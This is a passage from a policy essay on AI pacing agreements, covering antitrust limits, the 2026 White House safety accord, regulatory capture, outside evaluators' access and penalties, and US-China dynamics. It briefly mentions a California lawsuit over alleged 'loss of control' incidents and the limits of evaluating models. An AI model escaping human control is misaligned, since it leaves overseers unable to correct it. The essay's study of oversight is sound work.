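American antitrust law is a further obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of output among competitors. If they saw it as nothing more than that, it would be illegal whatever its purpose. A joint investment in safety research, with each firm setting its own timetable, would be much safer legally. Lawfare describes a more demanding scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails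 a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar models until the developer has dealt with the danger. Legal risk grows with the commitment a scheme requires, so the schemes that best prevent free riding also carry the most risk. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, which Olson thought easy, but it adds legal risk to the kind of cooperation he thought hard.

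Amodei suggested that the government could mediate or waive the antitrust restrictions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other incumbents. The suspicion has an economic basis. If each of five firms spends $20 billion a year on training mainly to keep up with the others, an agreement to halve that spending saves each of them $10 billion a year, apart from the gain in safety.

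Newcomers would limit both the safety and the profit from an agreement, just as they limit the profit from price-fixing in Olson's account. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it approached the performance of the best American models. In the five-firm example, the agreement is no longer worthwhile if outsiders undo more than half of the $4 billion safety benefit, because the remainder is less than the $2 billion cost.

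Observers disagree about how close other companies are to the leading AI firms. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks they will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case those two firms could slow frontier development by themselves. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites research in which the lead had alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. In that case, an agreement to slow development would need about fifteen members.

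### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These terms don't require any firm to hold back a model while its rivals carry on, so the companies could all sign without solving the problem of how to get every firm to hold back together.

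Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) asked them for details, and they reported more testing for flaws and more watermarking of AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the answers, said it was unclear whether the companies would have done the same without the commitments. Murdoch and Sandler had raised the same doubt about early cuts in CFCs.

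Voluntary promises may also keep stricter rules away. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998) models firms that restrain themselves to discourage consumers from entering politics. Suppose a campaign for a law would cost its supporters $50 million and win them safety worth $80 million. If the firms voluntarily provide half of that safety, the law would add only $40 million worth, less than the campaign would cost. The Cato Institute describes the American chemical manufacturers' association using voluntary environmental improvements in this way.

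It is hard to show that the accord deterred regulation. Trump already opposed new AI rules, so there was little federal regulation to deter. The accord did not stop California from suing OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Rules that raise rivals' costs

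Stigler would ask whether safety rules protect the largest firms from competition. A rule can do this if much of its cost is fixed. A $50 million annual audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a firm with $50 billion in sales, but 10 percent at a firm with $500 million. If the rule exempts the smaller firm, the larger firm loses this advantage, at least until the smaller one outgrows the exemption.

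The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the alleged strategy to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic medicines never reach the market.

The R Street Institute makes a subtler version of the charge, using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors. In the institute's account, AI safety advocates are sincere but give respectable cover to companies that want protection from competition. The companies have a motive, because prices for AI models of a given quality had fallen about 80 percent since 2023.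 They also know more than the officials who write the rules, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this problem is especially serious in fast-moving, concentrated industries. Entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company are a latent group in Olson's sense and cannot lobby for themselves.

Amodei replied that Anthropic favours rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. In a post reproduced by The Code, he pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said that Anthropic had objected to a lower threshold in SB 1047. The pacing that Anthropic prefers would hold back only the very best models and let companies that were catching up continue. Kahn adds that rules do not necessarily end competition, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

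These replies answer the charge about compliance costs fairly well, but they make pacing harder. A limit that spares challengers lets them soon build whatever the leaders have held back, while a limit that also binds challengers protects the leaders from competition. The dispute over open-weight models involves the same choice. In July, dozens of companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, put their names to a letter asking the US government to leave such models unrestricted. Anthropic did not sign. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei denied wanting a ban but acknowledged that one "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition".

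Such a ban would be the closest equivalent to the CFC ban, which removed the products that competed with DuPont's substitutes. The comparison is otherwise weak, because companies already pay for closed AI models, and a limit on pace would restrict the product that earns the leaders the most. In Oye and Maxwell's terms, pacing is therefore Olsonian for the leaders unless they save more on training than they lose in sales. The audits come closer to a Stiglerian rule, but the firms most certain to benefit are those that sell them, such as Accenture.

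The R Street Institute would instead rely on private standards, with competing certifiers who lose business if their assurances prove false. It gives credit-rating agencies as an example, but before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid those agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed.

### Callander's race between learning and power

Capture theories usually start with an established industry. In *Regulating AI* (2025), the political economist Steven Callander considers one that is still growing. He argues that policymakers learn what harm AI does mainly by watching people use it. As the industry grows, they learn faster, but it also gains political power. By the time they know which rule is best, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

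He lists four sources of that power: the number of votes in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy, money, and where the votes are. The first firms to succeed in the market are also the first to gain influence, and they can lobby for standards that favour their technical approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach, so other approaches may never be tried.

Suppose a year of growth gives policymakers 10 of the 50 points of knowledge they need to regulate the industry, and gives the industry 15 of the 60 points of power it needs to stop them. The industry gets there in four years, a year before policymakers. Halving its growth doubles both times, so it still finishes first, after eight years rather than ten. Slowing the industry helps policymakers only if they can also learn in some way that does not depend on its growth. If they gain another 2 points a year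 by studying existing models, they still finish slightly behind the industry at full speed, but at half speed they finish in about seven years, before the industry does. Amodei's case for pacing relies on this kind of learning, since he describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

Callander proposes two ways to weaken the link between market success and political power. First, Congress could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong. The Senate's 60-vote rule would then make that authority hard to take away. He prefers a new agency, and asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. Congress could instead clearly assign AI to an existing agency, so that firms cannot shop around for a friendly one. Second, the parts of the industry with the most money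 could be kept separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. Separate firms would also compete in politics, and their lobbying might reveal what each knows about the technology.

That last hope is in tension with his earlier work with H. Li, which found that more competition makes it harder to get firms to disclose possible harms. Callander also presents no data on AI. His example of political power is the crypto industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* says there is only weak evidence that this money changed results. In 2026 the AI industry had far more money and less public sympathy than before, and states had already passed laws it disliked. Growth seems to create opponents as well as influence, and Callander's account largely leaves out the opponents.

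His point about ignorance is stronger. SB 1047 set its thresholds by the computing power and money used in training. In the month of its veto, OpenAI released o1, a model whose answers improve when it uses more computing time to produce them. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped the bill, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They propose regulating large developers based on their spending on research or computing, which would let regulators act early without knowing which technical measure will matter.

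### Monitoring and penalties

The accord meets some of the conditions that Ostrom's principles suggest an agreement among the firms would need to last. Its membership is known, and the members help write its standards. But it leaves out developers elsewhere, including Moonshot AI, and antitrust law limits the members' right to make their own rules. It also has no legal force and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, no common auditor or testing method.

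The companies have done more to meet the monitoring principle than any other. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they have less access than an employee would. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers available to Transluce. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomed the choice of assessors, also concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

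Apollo's terms give it some independence. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

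Ostrom's monitors answered to the resource users, and the official in Törbel gained by catching rule-breakers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose a client if it reports too many problems. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

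Evaluating an AI model is also much harder than counting cows. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

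Penalties are the clearest gap. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties (Karpf 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). An evaluator who finds a breach of the accord can report it but cannot fine anyone. State law provides some penalties, but at its August rate of revenue, Anthropic would take in SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in less than ten minutes. Small fines worked in the villages Ostrom studied, but the neighbours there mostly wanted to comply.

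Ostrom's work may not apply to these firms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapts her principles to AI resources that people own or manage together, where the users share the benefits and the damage. Frontier firms could harm outsiders and could form a cartel, and her 1990 study excluded groups that could do either. A study of the Montreal Protocol by Epstein and his co-authors suggests that the protocol's success may have come from many conditions interacting, so better monitoring alone might achieve little.

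### The United States and China as pushers or draggers

An agreement among American firms would not include China, and Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory concerns pollution, so extending it to AI means treating slower progress as the abatement cost and exposure to AI disasters as vulnerability. In those terms, Trump saw a high abatement cost.

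Each country's losses depend on the kind of limit. If American firms are eight months ahead, a freeze on both countries prevents China from catching up, while a ceiling at the current American level lets China catch up and ends the American lead. Britain's objection to the baseline year for sulphur cuts also concerned how a limit's design divides losses among countries.

Amodei combined pacing with tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would further raise the cost to China. An Anthropic paper on the two countries' prospects for 2028 urges democracies not to squander their lead in computing power. Unsurprisingly, China's *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

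On these assumptions both governments are draggers, or intermediates if they take the danger seriously. The United States might become a pusher if an AI system caused serious damage at home and if it could check that Chinese developers were slowing down too. Damage at home changed West Germany's position on acid rain when its forests were dying. China might become a pusher if a treaty left it room to catch up or relaxed the controls on chips. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. This shows that China is willing to regulate harms it perceives at home, though such rules don't limit how capable its models become.

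Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory does not handle rivalry well, because its two measures treat each country's cost as independent of what other countries do. Lower pollution in Russia benefited Finland without making it weaker. But governments that see AI as a contest may value progress mainly because the other side lacks it, in which case one country's abatement cost depends on what the other does.

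### Whether the costs are concentrated

Over a billion people use AI products, and many businesses depend on them, so the firms would not bear the whole cost of regulation. How much reaches users depends on the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that regulating models puts the burden of compliance on developers, while regulating uses puts it first on the businesses that adopt AI. If five developers each pay $50 million a year for audits and pass all of it on to a billion users, the direct cost is concentrated on the developers, but each user pays only 25 cents a year, which hardly anyone would notice.

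A slowdown is different because users could bear most of the costs. If a year's delay deprived each of a billion users of $20 worth of better service, they would lose $20 billion in total, twice the $10 billion that the five firms lose in the earlier example. Costs and benefits would then both be mostly diffuse, which Wilson classifies as majoritarian politics. Some users, such as software companies built on a frontier model, would lose much more than $20 and so have a concentrated stake. Countries without a leading developer also have a concentrated stake. Kahn reports that after Washington temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June, the British government was assessing how losing access to American models would harm its economy and security.

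The people with the most to lose from a delay in AI may not know who they are. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, some patients would die because of a delay. They could not organise against it in advance, just as the people a CFC ban would save could not organise for the ban.

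A slowdown would have concentrated beneficiaries too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, teachers, health workers, financial firms and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens. Many have professional associations or unions with lobbying experience. The paper warns that frontier firms could capture a central AI regulator, but that this is far from the only danger. Established professions could press the same regulator to protect their jobs, which might make its rules stricter than safety requires.
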